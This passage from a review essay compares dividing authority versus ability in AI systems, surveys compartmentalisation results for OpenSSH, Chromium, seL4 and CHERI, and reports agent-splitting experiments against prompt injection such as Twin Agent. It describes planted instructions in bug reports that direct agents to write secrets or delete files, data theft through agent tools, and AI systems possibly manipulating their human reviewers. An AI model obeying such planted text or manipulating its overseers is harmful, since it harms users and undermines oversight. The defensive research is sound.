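Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to examine, which data to learn from and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no outside actions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent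 has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument about intelligence covers two kinds of action that need different amounts of authority. Choosing which part of a picture to examine, or which examples to train on, happens inside the computation, while running experiments or searching the internet requires some access to the outside world. Much of what Gwern describes is therefore compatible with a tightly confined system. The economic argument is harder to answer because users save time by letting the system act, which requires giving it authority.

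Drexler accepts part of this argument. The AI services he describes can include agents, and he expects competition in markets and on battlefields to push people to hand fast tactical decisions to AI. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, which have higher stakes but are less urgent, so people have time to evaluate advice. He also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without approving every step. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many valuable decisions are urgent.

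### How lumpy tasks are

Hanson, an economist, frames the dispute as a question about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that separate systems would perform much less efficiently than a single system. If lumps are small, an economy of narrow services can compete. If one lump contains most valuable tasks, someone will build a single system to perform them, and its goals will matter a great deal. In the earlier benefit model, this is the question of how much of the value lies in pairs of functions that a boundary would separate.

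Hanson compares the choice between one general AI system and many narrow ones to the question of how large firms become. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms. Economists have since studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy from others. Making something in-house tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics overlook this history, and also overlook how often people who tried to build large programs without much internal structure were disappointed. He traces Drexler's model to 1988 work with Miller, whose case for fine-grained authority appears above. Drexler and Miller imagined computer systems as markets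 of small modules with their own resources and property rights.

The critics Hanson quotes expect capability to be concentrated in larger systems. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, points to image recognition and language processing, where systems trained on a whole task replaced systems that engineers had assembled from parts. Shah expected services to come first, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. That critic also expects developers to merge services that need similar abilities.

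Large companies are inefficient partly because people communicate slowly and need layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents can exchange far more information and may not need deep hierarchies. That makes it easier to run one large organisation, but also easier for many small ones to trade. The comparison with firms can't establish which effect is greater.

### Drexler's forecasts and the agents of 2026

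Drexler presents his model as both a description of how AI is developing and advice on how to develop it. He forecasts that AI will automate AI research, that comprehensive AI services will arrive before powerful general agents, and that developers will have little practical reason to build such agents. He advises building systems from task-focused components with controlled connections. This advice could be good even if the forecasts are wrong, but it would then be harder to get anyone to follow it.

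Four years after the report, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex. He now considered general agents easier to build and likely to appear, but he still saw no persuasive case that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. Developers could adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training or instructions, so general ability made specialisation easier.

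He also saw language models as a partial answer to Gwern's argument about learning, because they had acquired broad knowledge from text without acting in the world. However, he found them far from reassuring. A model that has learned to imitate people can imitate a scheming agent when prompted, even if it has no lasting goals of its own. Gwern drew a similar lesson from GPT-3, an early language model.

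The general-purpose agents of 2026 are stronger evidence against Drexler's forecast about incentives. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models were limited to software tasks of under three hours. The best agents now regularly complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and companies compete to sell them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to customer demand for agents. Gwern's forecast has been more accurate on this point. Shah's example of end-to-end training also looks prescient, since one model now does many tasks that engineers once assigned to separate systems.

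These agents do not settle the whole dispute. Drexler's main target was an agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals, while today's products mostly take tasks from users, and companies train them centrally and release them in versions. Many also work in teams. A model with general abilities also doesn't need broad authority. A company can run one copy with access only to the mail and another with access only to the accounts. Both copies keep all the model's abilities, but each can do only part of the damage that a copy with both kinds of access could do. The commercial success of general models therefore shows that dividing ability has serious drawbacks, but not how serious the drawbacks of dividing authority are.

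Another objection to AI services is that those that increase risk may arrive before those that reduce it. Finding ways to break into computers may need only narrow technical skill, while judging whether a plan is good for people may need broad reasoning. Drexler replies that developers can influence the order. He recommended early work on models that predict, from large collections of text and video, what people would approve of, and he later said that language models had provided this. Language models do show that at least one useful safety service need not arrive late. But a system may still take actions that it predicts people would disapprove of, and a malicious user can ignore its predictions. The objection still applies to services that have to stop other people's systems, because they must keep pace with those systems.

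### Economies of agents

If many companies and individuals run agents that trade with each other, no single developer designs the whole system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents do business. Such an economy may have no effective boundary, although the word "sandbox" suggests one. The paper classifies these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside can affect the human economy and the reverse.

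| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A sealed market for safe experiments | A working market with designed controls on its links to the outside |
| Emergent | Partial separation, if people and agents find it hard to trade with each other | Agents simply take part in the human economy |

Tomašev and colleagues forecast that, without a change of course, the agent economy will be emergent and permeable. They describe permeability as a collective property. A company can confine its own agents, but it can't decide how closely agents in general are tied to banks, shops and employers. Sealing off an agent economy would require many parties to act together, and each might profit from staying connected. By contrast, the owner of a mail server can split it into compartments without anyone else's cooperation.

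Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for virtual currency from the other, which it then spends on a request that matters more to its user. For this to work, information about the users' preferences must enter the market, and a real booking must come out. If the market were completely sealed, the agents could negotiate but nobody would get a room. Tomašev and colleagues therefore write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", although they see a role for sealed environments in testing agents for high-risk sectors.

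Harm can pass between a market of AI agents and the wider economy by the same routes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and a crash among AI agents could similarly spread to people's savings. Fraud between agents costs someone real money if their market is open to the wider economy, whereas in a sealed market it is only simulated. Agents that take over paid work can displace human employees. Preliminary studies also suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so wealthier users, who can afford those assistants, could gain an advantage very quickly. Harm can also enter the agent market from outside, since criminals can build websites that trick visiting agents into spending their users' money.

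The remedies in both papers are design proposals. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated overseers would freeze suspicious transactions and refer only the hardest cases to people. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues also propose routing agents' access to outside data through approved gateways and requiring human approval before agents' outputs affect real systems. They would separate markets for running code from markets for data, so that requests between them must pass a monitored checkpoint. They acknowledge a "leakage problem": the market is valuable only because it can affect the world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible route for harm.

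Human approval is the most doubtful of these controls. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day and each reviewer can check 500. Checking every transaction would take 2,000 reviewers, and a team of 20 would leave 99% unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

The agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks for their users, which makes the forecast of a large agent economy more plausible. But they are not evidence that a separate currency would contain a crash. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing this in supervised trials with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles.

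Such trials would need to measure each channel separately, because an economy can be open to money and closed to data, or the reverse. A daily limit on currency exchange would slow the spread of a financial crash but would not stop an agent from revealing its user's budget in a negotiation. To prevent such disclosures, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove that its user can afford a purchase without revealing how much money the user has.

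## Measurements of compartmentalised conventional software

The boundaries proposed for agent economies exist only as designs. Conventional programs offer firmer evidence, because engineers have split many of them and recorded how much work this took and which flaws the boundaries would have contained. These splits divide a program's authority but leave its abilities largely intact, so they don't show what happens when developers divide the abilities.

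### The two processes of OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to remote computers. Its server needs administrator privileges throughout each session, for instance to open terminals, and it must also interpret data from anyone who connects. Originally one process did both, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the network code could take control of the whole machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the work of handling each connection between two processes.

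The monitor keeps the administrator's authority, and a worker process handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, the worker runs under an account with no privileges and can access only an empty folder, in which it cannot create files. It must send the monitor a request for anything that needs more authority. It can request the numbers needed to set up encryption, a signature to prove the server's identity, a check that a user name is valid, and a check of the password or key.

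The monitor tracks the login and accepts only requests that belong to the current stage. The worker may make the first two requests once each, then ask only about the user name, and after that submit passwords or keys. Any other request makes the monitor shut down. The monitor's replies also reveal little. For example, the worker receives a signature but never the server's private key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server.

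After a successful login, the worker hands over the session state and exits, and the monitor starts a new worker with the user's authority. An attacker who takes over the new worker can do only what that user could already do.

Provos and his co-authors changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Including the libraries OpenSSH uses, 32% of the code still ran with special privileges. They estimated that two-thirds of future mistakes would give an attacker no extra authority, if mistakes are spread evenly through the code.

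They also checked five serious flaws found in OpenSSH or its libraries, some after the split was designed. Three had let strangers take over the machine without logging in, and two had let ordinary users become administrators. The split would have contained all five. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so no audit of OpenSSH's code could have found it. This is a problem for Bernstein's advice to concentrate on removing bugs, because programmers also depend on code they did not write. Containment was incomplete, though, because a hijacked worker could still open network connections from the server, and other machines might trust them.

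The split barely slowed the program, because large amounts of data never cross the boundary. Sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Users kept the program's functions, and OpenSSH documentation now describes the separation as mandatory. In the benefit model's terms, there are few crossings, and nearly all of them work.

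### Past browser flaws in a new design

Larger studies take flaws found in monoliths and judge what each would have allowed in a compartmentalised design. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) did this for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Chromium runs its rendering engine, the code that interprets web pages, in a sandbox. A second part, the browser kernel, has the user's authority and handles files, windows and (at that time) the network.

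Barth and his co-authors examined all 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. For each, they recorded what an attacker could gain and which part of Chromium would have contained the faulty code. They concentrated on the 54 flaws that let attackers run code of their own choosing. Of these, 38 (70%) would have been in the sandboxed rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel. They could not classify the other five, four of which involved plug-ins.

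The 70% figure depends on which harms count. Barth and his co-authors aimed to stop attackers from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs and reading the user's files. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could still read every saved password and act on any website as the user. For someone who keeps their money and email in web accounts, the sandbox contained much less than 70% of the harm.

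More sandboxing would have done little to protect the browser kernel. Eight of its 11 flaws came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to send requests to the operating system.

The need to work with existing websites also limited how strictly Chromium could isolate its parts. Barth and his co-authors note that a browser is only as useful as the sites it can display, and Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests. To upload a file, the user picks it in a dialog box, which also grants permission to upload it, much as in Polaris. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full authority, because confining them might have broken them. Stricter designs lost more functionality or compatibility. One product ran Firefox in a virtual machine that could not read any of the user's files, even those the user wanted to upload.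 SubOS, a research browser that isolated pages with different addresses from each other, did not work with many websites.

One test used the actual sandbox rather than a hypothetical design. After building the sandbox but before releasing the browser, the developers learned that Chromium's XML library had a flaw that let a malicious page fetch other documents. They wrote an attack and tried it. The browser kernel blocked access to the user's files, as the sandbox was built to do, but still fetched pages from other websites.

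### Critical Linux flaws under a microkernel

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the machine. The monolithic Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, including the file system, network code and device drivers. A microkernel keeps only the essentials, and the other services run as separate processes with limited authority. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,000 lines, few enough that researchers were able to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification.

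Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical in late 2017. They imagined an seL4-based operating system with all of Linux's functions, running a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them independently judged how each flaw would affect that application, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify, which left 112.

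| What an attacker could still do to the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 29% |
| Nothing, if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Deny it one service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Read or alter its data through one service | 43 | 38% |
| As much as in Linux | 5 | 4% |

The first group includes a flaw in a driver for wireless devices. In Linux, an attacker could use it to run code with the kernel's full authority. In the imagined system, the driver would be a separate process, and the application would not depend on it. One of the five flaws that remained critical was in a touchscreen driver, which could overwrite the software that starts the phone before the kernel runs.

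Biggs and his co-authors emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. This figure includes 43 flaws that would still let an attacker read or alter the application's data, which count as no longer critical because the attacker would not control the whole machine. The 40% of flaws that would do no harm and the 57% that would at worst interrupt a service are more useful figures for the owner of the data.

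The study concludes that the monolithic design is a root cause of most compromises, but it doesn't establish this because it counts flaws rather than break-ins. It gives good reason to think that the structure of an operating system strongly affects how much of the system a given flaw can affect.

### Weaknesses of judging old flaws against a hypothetical design

Both studies rely on judgements about systems that did not contain the flaws, and small assumptions can change the result. Biggs and his co-authors discuss a file-system flaw that would expose stored data. In their text, they assume that the application encrypts its files and score the flaw only as a loss of service, but in their full table they also score it as a loss of confidentiality and integrity. They acknowledge that most current applications do not protect themselves from the operating system in this way, so their figures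 describe what is achievable.

A list of past flaws in a monolith also cannot include the flaws that splitting it would introduce. A split program has new code at its internal boundaries, and some of that code will be wrong. People found the Linux flaws by looking for ways into a monolith, so they had no reason to look for ways across such boundaries. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledges that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. Both studies also assess each flaw separately, although attackers can combine two, using one to enter a compartment and another to leave it.

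Counts of flaws are uneven. Barth and his co-authors point out that a single Firefox entry often covered 20 or 30 bugs, and that makers of closed-source browsers did not have to register flaws they found themselves. Some assumptions in the Linux study make the microkernel look worse, such as treating control of the screen as a serious harm for every application. On balance, though, the omissions probably make the compartmentalised designs look better than they would be in use.

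### What Site Isolation cost Chrome

Chrome's developers later dealt with the main harm that the 2008 design had not addressed. Site Isolation limits each rendering process to documents from one website, so an attacker who takes over one site's process can't simply read the user's data from another. The discovery of Spectre and similar attacks made the change more urgent. These attacks exploit the way processors run instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, and a malicious page could use one to read data elsewhere in its own process even if the browser had no bugs.

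In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without Site Isolation, for two weeks in October 2018. The median number of rendering processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process did less work, so total memory use rose by only 9–13%. The time until a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25%, for example from 457 to 467 milliseconds. The delay was larger when users pressed the back button. Those pages often load from the computer's own storage, so there is no wait for the network during which the browser can start a new process. At the 25th percentile of these page loads (a quarter were faster), the time rose by 28%, from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

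Results were different in laboratory tests, where Reis and his co-authors opened one page at a time. Memory use rose by 89% for a gaming site that needed ten processes. Real users keep several tabs open, and tabs from the same site can share processes. The extra memory a boundary requires therefore depends heavily on how people use the program.

Site Isolation also restored some useful functions by letting Chrome reverse earlier defences against Spectre. Browser makers had made clocks less precise and disabled a feature that lets parts of a web application share memory, which disrupted programs such as AutoCAD. They had also added checks to their JavaScript compilers that slowed some programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation is an exception to the usual trade-off because adding one boundary made more disruptive restrictions unnecessary.

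Chrome required much more work than OpenSSH, taking five years, about 350 contributors and roughly 450,000 new or changed lines of code. A web page often includes frames from other sites, such as advertisements, and Chrome's older code was written for pages that ran in a single process. Searching for a word on a page, printing it or reading it aloud now required several processes to work together without revealing one site's data to another. The developers had to restore the benefits of integration one feature at a time.

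They also left some data unprotected so that existing sites would keep working. Pages may still load images, video and scripts from other sites, and a filter tries to block only files that are likely to be private. The filter inspects the beginning of each file because websites often label files wrongly. It blocks less than 1% of responses, but would have blocked 20% if it had relied on the labels.

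There is less evidence on reduced harm than on overhead. Between 2014 and 2018, people reported 94 Chrome flaws that let one site read another's documents. Site Isolation blocks such attacks by design, within its stated limits. Nine of these flaws were reported in the six months before its release and two in the six months after, and Site Isolation contained both of the later ones. The numbers are small, and Reis and his co-authors expected researchers to turn to other methods, such as tricking the browser into putting two sites in one process. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* later reported that the Chrome team had fixed bypasses in several features, including payments, and had extended Site Isolation to Android.

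Chromium has continued to divide its authority, and its *Security for Agents* lists separate processes for graphics and the network. But further division may add little benefit. TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* describes a Google analysis of 912 serious bugs, which concluded that sandboxing and Site Isolation were reaching their limits. This fits the loss model, in which each added compartment helps less than the one before.

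### Boundaries enforced by hardware

Running each compartment in a separate process is a heavyweight approach, since every crossing between compartments involves the operating system. Biggs et al. put a message and its reply at 500 to 800 processor cycles on a fast microkernel, which is a fraction of a microsecond. Heiser (2025), a long-standing advocate of microkernels, estimates in *Why change the kernel ...?* that the total overhead for a busy system is about 4%. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement. It assumes 61,000 requests to the operating system per second, two return trips per request and 1,000 cycles per trip, which uses 122 million of the processor's 3 billion cycles per second.

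CHERI, a set of extensions to computer processors, is meant to make it practical to divide software into smaller compartments. It gives a program a hardware version of Hardy's unforgeable tickets. Each ticket specifies a region of memory and what its holder may do there, and the processor blocks any access outside those limits. Compartments can then share one process, and one can give another access to a few bytes without copying them.

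Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, tried two schemes on Morello, a research processor with CHERI built in. In the first, they rewrote five short functions in libsodium, a cryptography library, so that each could reach only its own data and any data its caller shared with it. A programmer who knew the technology needed no more than two hours for each function, and the slowdown was 0.1% to 12.2%. Large compartments would take much more effort, because programmers have to convert the pointers by hand.

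Their second scheme gives two compartments a common region of memory, and the programmer only has to mark which data belongs there. They used it to separate the file-system code beneath the database SQLite from the rest of the system. Although the file-system compartment had about 5,800 lines of code, separating it took under two days and required changing fewer than 300 lines. The separation increased running time by 119.9%. The scheme also gives weaker protection, since both compartments can reach everything in the shared region at all times. Three compartments cannot share the same region.

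The difference in speed came mainly from how often each program switched compartments. The slowest libsodium arrangement switched 0.67 times per 1,000 instructions, while SQLite switched 2.49 times. A typical switch took a little under 400 cycles, so SQLite's switches could add almost 1,000 cycles to every 1,000 instructions. On a processor that completes about one instruction per cycle, that alone would nearly double the running time.

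The position of a boundary can affect speed more than the number of compartments does. Isolating only libsodium's encryption function slowed the tests more than isolating all five functions, because the encryption function kept calling a helper on the other side of the boundary. Placing boundaries where a program rarely crosses them, as OpenSSH does, therefore saves time as well as improving security.

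*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) tested how well such compartments resist attack by running a malicious library against programs on both operating systems. Morello Linux had no built-in protection for compartments beyond the hardware tickets, and its security depended more on developers writing careful code. Yet sample code that made full use of the tickets stopped some attacks that CheriBSD needed separate defences to stop. Programmers still have to decide what each side of a boundary receives, even when the hardware can enforce that boundary.

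*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes the two most prominent implementations of CHERI, Morello and CHERIoT (a design for small embedded devices), as industry prototypes. The overheads measured on Morello may therefore differ from those of future commercial chips.

### Testing the interfaces between compartments

The retrospective studies assume that an attacker who takes over one compartment stays there. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see which make it fail.

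The tool ConfFuzz starts with an ordinary monolithic program and treats one part of it, such as an image library, as if an attacker controlled it. Each time that part exchanges data with the rest of the program, ConfFuzz may change the values exchanged or the memory they share. If the rest of the program then makes an invalid memory access, this reveals a possible route across the boundary. ConfFuzz repeats the attack to find the smallest set of changes that causes the failure.

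Lefeuvre and his co-authors applied the tool to 39 arrangements of 25 popular applications. Earlier projects had used 16 of these arrangements to demonstrate compartmentalisation. After removing duplicates from 15,371 crashes, they were left with 629 distinct flaws. Only three arrangements had none. Of the flaws, 379 let a sandboxed part attack the program around it, and in 105 of these the attacker could influence which part of the program's memory was written to. The other 250 let the rest of the program attack a protected part, called a safebox.

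The image program ImageMagick shows how a single flaw can defeat a sandbox. An earlier project had isolated Ghostscript, a library with a record of serious flaws. But ImageMagick gives Ghostscript a function for delivering messages, and that function copies each message to any address Ghostscript supplies. A hijacked Ghostscript can therefore overwrite ImageMagick's memory repeatedly. This flaw, known as a confused deputy, was harmless while both parts had the same authority. Lefeuvre and his co-authors also extracted secret keys from a safebox around part of the encryption library OpenSSL.

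The number of functions in an interface did not predict how many flaws it had. A compression module for the web server lighttpd had six functions and 26 flaws, while one interface to the XML library libxml2 had 47 functions and no flaws. The complexity of the data crossing the interface mattered more, and a few complicated objects often accounted for most of an interface's flaws. Fixing these flaws often meant redesigning part of the software, because adding checks was not enough.

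These results do not mean that 36 of 39 real sandboxes fail. Most of the programs were monoliths whose developers never intended the boundary, and anyone splitting one carefully would fix some of the flaws first. Some of the crashes would only stop the program. But ConfFuzz did not look for leaks of secret data, and in many arrangements it reached only a fraction of the interface. It also found flaws in a boundary used in practice, between the processes of the Nginx web server.

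A flawed boundary can make an attack harder, because the attacker needs one flaw to enter a compartment and a second to leave it, but it does not contain an attacker who has both. In the loss model, q is close to 0 only if someone has designed the interface for distrust, as Provos and his co-authors did with their short list of strictly checked requests. Placing a boundary around existing code may leave q high. The estimates of 70% for browser flaws and 57% for Linux flaws therefore depend on interfaces that those studies did not test.

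### Why production software still uses manual splits

Lefeuvre and colleagues reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems to compare what researchers build with what companies use. They selected the research by screening the titles of 9,083 papers from leading conferences between 2003 and 2023, then adding influential work from other sources. They found that mainstream software, where it is compartmentalised at all, mostly relies on boundaries that developers draw by hand, custom communication code and older mechanisms such as processes, whereas recent research concentrates on automatic tools and lighter mechanisms.

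An automatic tool that analyses the source code without running it keeps the program working but tends to give compartments too much authority. A tool that monitors the running program grants only the authority used while it monitors, so the program may fail when someone uses it in a new way. Faster computers won't solve either problem. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much excess authority the first kind of tool grants.

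Older mechanisms have practical advantages. Processes are available on ordinary computers, and Provos and his co-authors needed no special support from the operating system. Crossing between processes is slow, but this matters little if the boundary is placed where crossings are rare. Newer methods often let compartments share memory and call each other as if they were still one program, which makes an existing program easier to split. According to the review, this approach considerably reduces security and performance, since shared memory exposes more to a hijacked compartment than checked messages do.

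Real deployments also need to keep working when a compartment fails, but few research designs can do this. Restarting a crashed compartment can leave it with a different record of events from its neighbours, and the designer has to consider every combination of failures.

For a well-placed boundary, expert labour is often a greater burden than added computing time. Site Isolation added a few per cent to page loading time but took five years to build. OpenSSH needed far fewer changes, but its developers had to understand every privileged step of a login. A company pays for such work at the start to guard against a break-in that may never happen. Lefeuvre and colleagues give the example of isolating cryptographic keys, which researchers have recommended for years but which no leading cryptography library does in a practical way. The measurements come mostly from projects that succeeded, so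 they may understate the labour and slowdown a typical developer would face.

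## Experiments that split an AI agent's authority

OpenSSH keeps strangers' data away from the process that has administrator privileges. Researchers have tried the same split on AI agents. They have one model read untrusted material without access to tools, and give the tools to a second model that never sees that material. An instruction planted in a web page can then hijack only the first model, which cannot act on it.

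The channel between the two models is harder to design than the one in OpenSSH. OpenSSH's worker sends requests in a fixed format that ordinary code can check, whereas a language model sends text, and any text may contain an instruction. Most of the experiments therefore vary what may pass between the models and count completed tasks and successful attacks.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023) proposed the two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is conventional software, runs the tools and moves data between the two models.

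For example, when a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email as, say, VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the user on the privileged model's command. The privileged model receives only the two names, so nothing in the email can affect which tools it uses.

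Under this arrangement, the privileged model can pass on text it has not seen, for instance as the body of a message, but cannot base a decision on that text. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is a valid category and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. The user also still sees the quarantined model's output, and if an attacker hijacks that model, its output might persuade the user to paste private data into a malicious website.

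### The rule about three permissions

People who connect ready-made tools to an agent usually can't redesign it. Willison later offered them a simpler rule. An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world. The mail assistant described earlier has all three permissions. In the GitHub attack, a single tool supplied all three.

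When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the makers usually blocked the route by which stolen data left. No maker can do this for a user who mixes tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises such users to avoid the combination. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. An attacker who tried 20 different versions against such a filter could expect one to get through.

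The rule covers only theft, so a hijacked agent that can delete files may still do serious damage. Applying it also prevents the agent from doing any legitimate task that needs the missing permission, as with the mail assistant.

### Designs that rule out some tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they look for agents that do useful work within limits. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, including Willison's.

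| Design | How it limits the agent | Example of a task it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Acting on what a search finds |
| Plan, then execute | The agent commits to its steps before it reads untrusted data | Following up a request discovered in an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Reconciling the wording of two contracts |
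| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Choosing the next step from an email's free text |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it | Rewriting the program after a surprising result |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | Tailoring the reply to a detail of the request |

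An attacker keeps some influence under most of these designs, but often no more than they already had. For example, an assistant might use map-reduce to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the model reading it into classifying it as one of those invoices, but the attacker could have achieved the same by writing a fake invoice.

The six designs suit software engineering poorly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the two-model design to it. In their safest version, the programming agent never sees outside documentation. A quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent loses the explanations and examples. Willison, commenting on their paper, doubts that even 30-character names are safe, since a creative attacker might fit a destructive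 suggestion into one.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets more information through but still blocks free text. The reading model may send only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the designer has vetted. The paper gives the example of an agent that repairs bugs. Strangers write the bug reports, so a strict split hides the reports from the model that edits the code, which then has to guess what is wrong among possibly thousands of files. With restricted values, the reading model can send the file name, line number and type of bug.

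They also built a shopping agent that turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. Neither number can express a command, and Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long series of numbers could encode text. A hijacked reading model can still give a bad product ten out of ten, as a dishonest reviewer could. The method limits the agent most when the designer has not foreseen which facts will matter, because the reading model can't describe a bug that fits none of the listed types.

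### Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text across the boundary but limits its length. Only the Explore Agent can read untrusted material, and only the Safe Agent can carry out privileged actions. Before each action, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint. The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step, which takes far fewer words than summarising the whole bug report.

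The main experiment used 232 bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from GitHub projects. Hu and colleagues added an instruction to each bug report that told the agent either to write a secret code into a new file or to delete an existing file. The Safe Agent could read and change the project's code and run commands, but it never saw the report.

The undivided agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 61.2% of the repairs and obeyed the planted instruction in 97.0% of cases. When the agent was split in two with no channel between the halves, it completed no repairs and never obeyed the instruction. When the channel allowed hints of at most 100 characters, the agent completed 62.5% of the repairs and no attack succeeded.

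The version with no channel resembles the sealed compartments in the earlier model. The acting half had all of GPT-5.2's abilities and full authority over the code, yet it repaired nothing because it received no information about which bug to fix. A channel of a hundred characters per step restored the whole benefit. The slightly higher completion rate with hints reflects three extra repairs (145 instead of 142), too few to show that splitting an agent improves it.

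Hu and colleagues also tried two sets of office tasks. The first, AgentDojo, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: a workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. The second consists of 60 tasks in finance and customer management from DecodingTrust-Agent.

| Tasks | Model | Agent | Task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 61.2% | 97.0% |
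| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 | Split, no channel | 0% | 0% |
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undivided | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
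| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undivided | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known agent that writes its program in advance. The comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it 3 attempts at each plan instead of the usual 10 to save computing time. Its developers had reported a completion rate of about 35%, which is still little more than half of Twin Agent's rate.

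The AgentDojo average held steady, but completion of Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7% (from 19 of 21 tasks to 14). The split agent completed three more travel tasks, two more banking tasks and one more workspace task, so it finished one task ahead overall. Someone who uses an agent mainly for messaging would lose about a quarter of its benefit.

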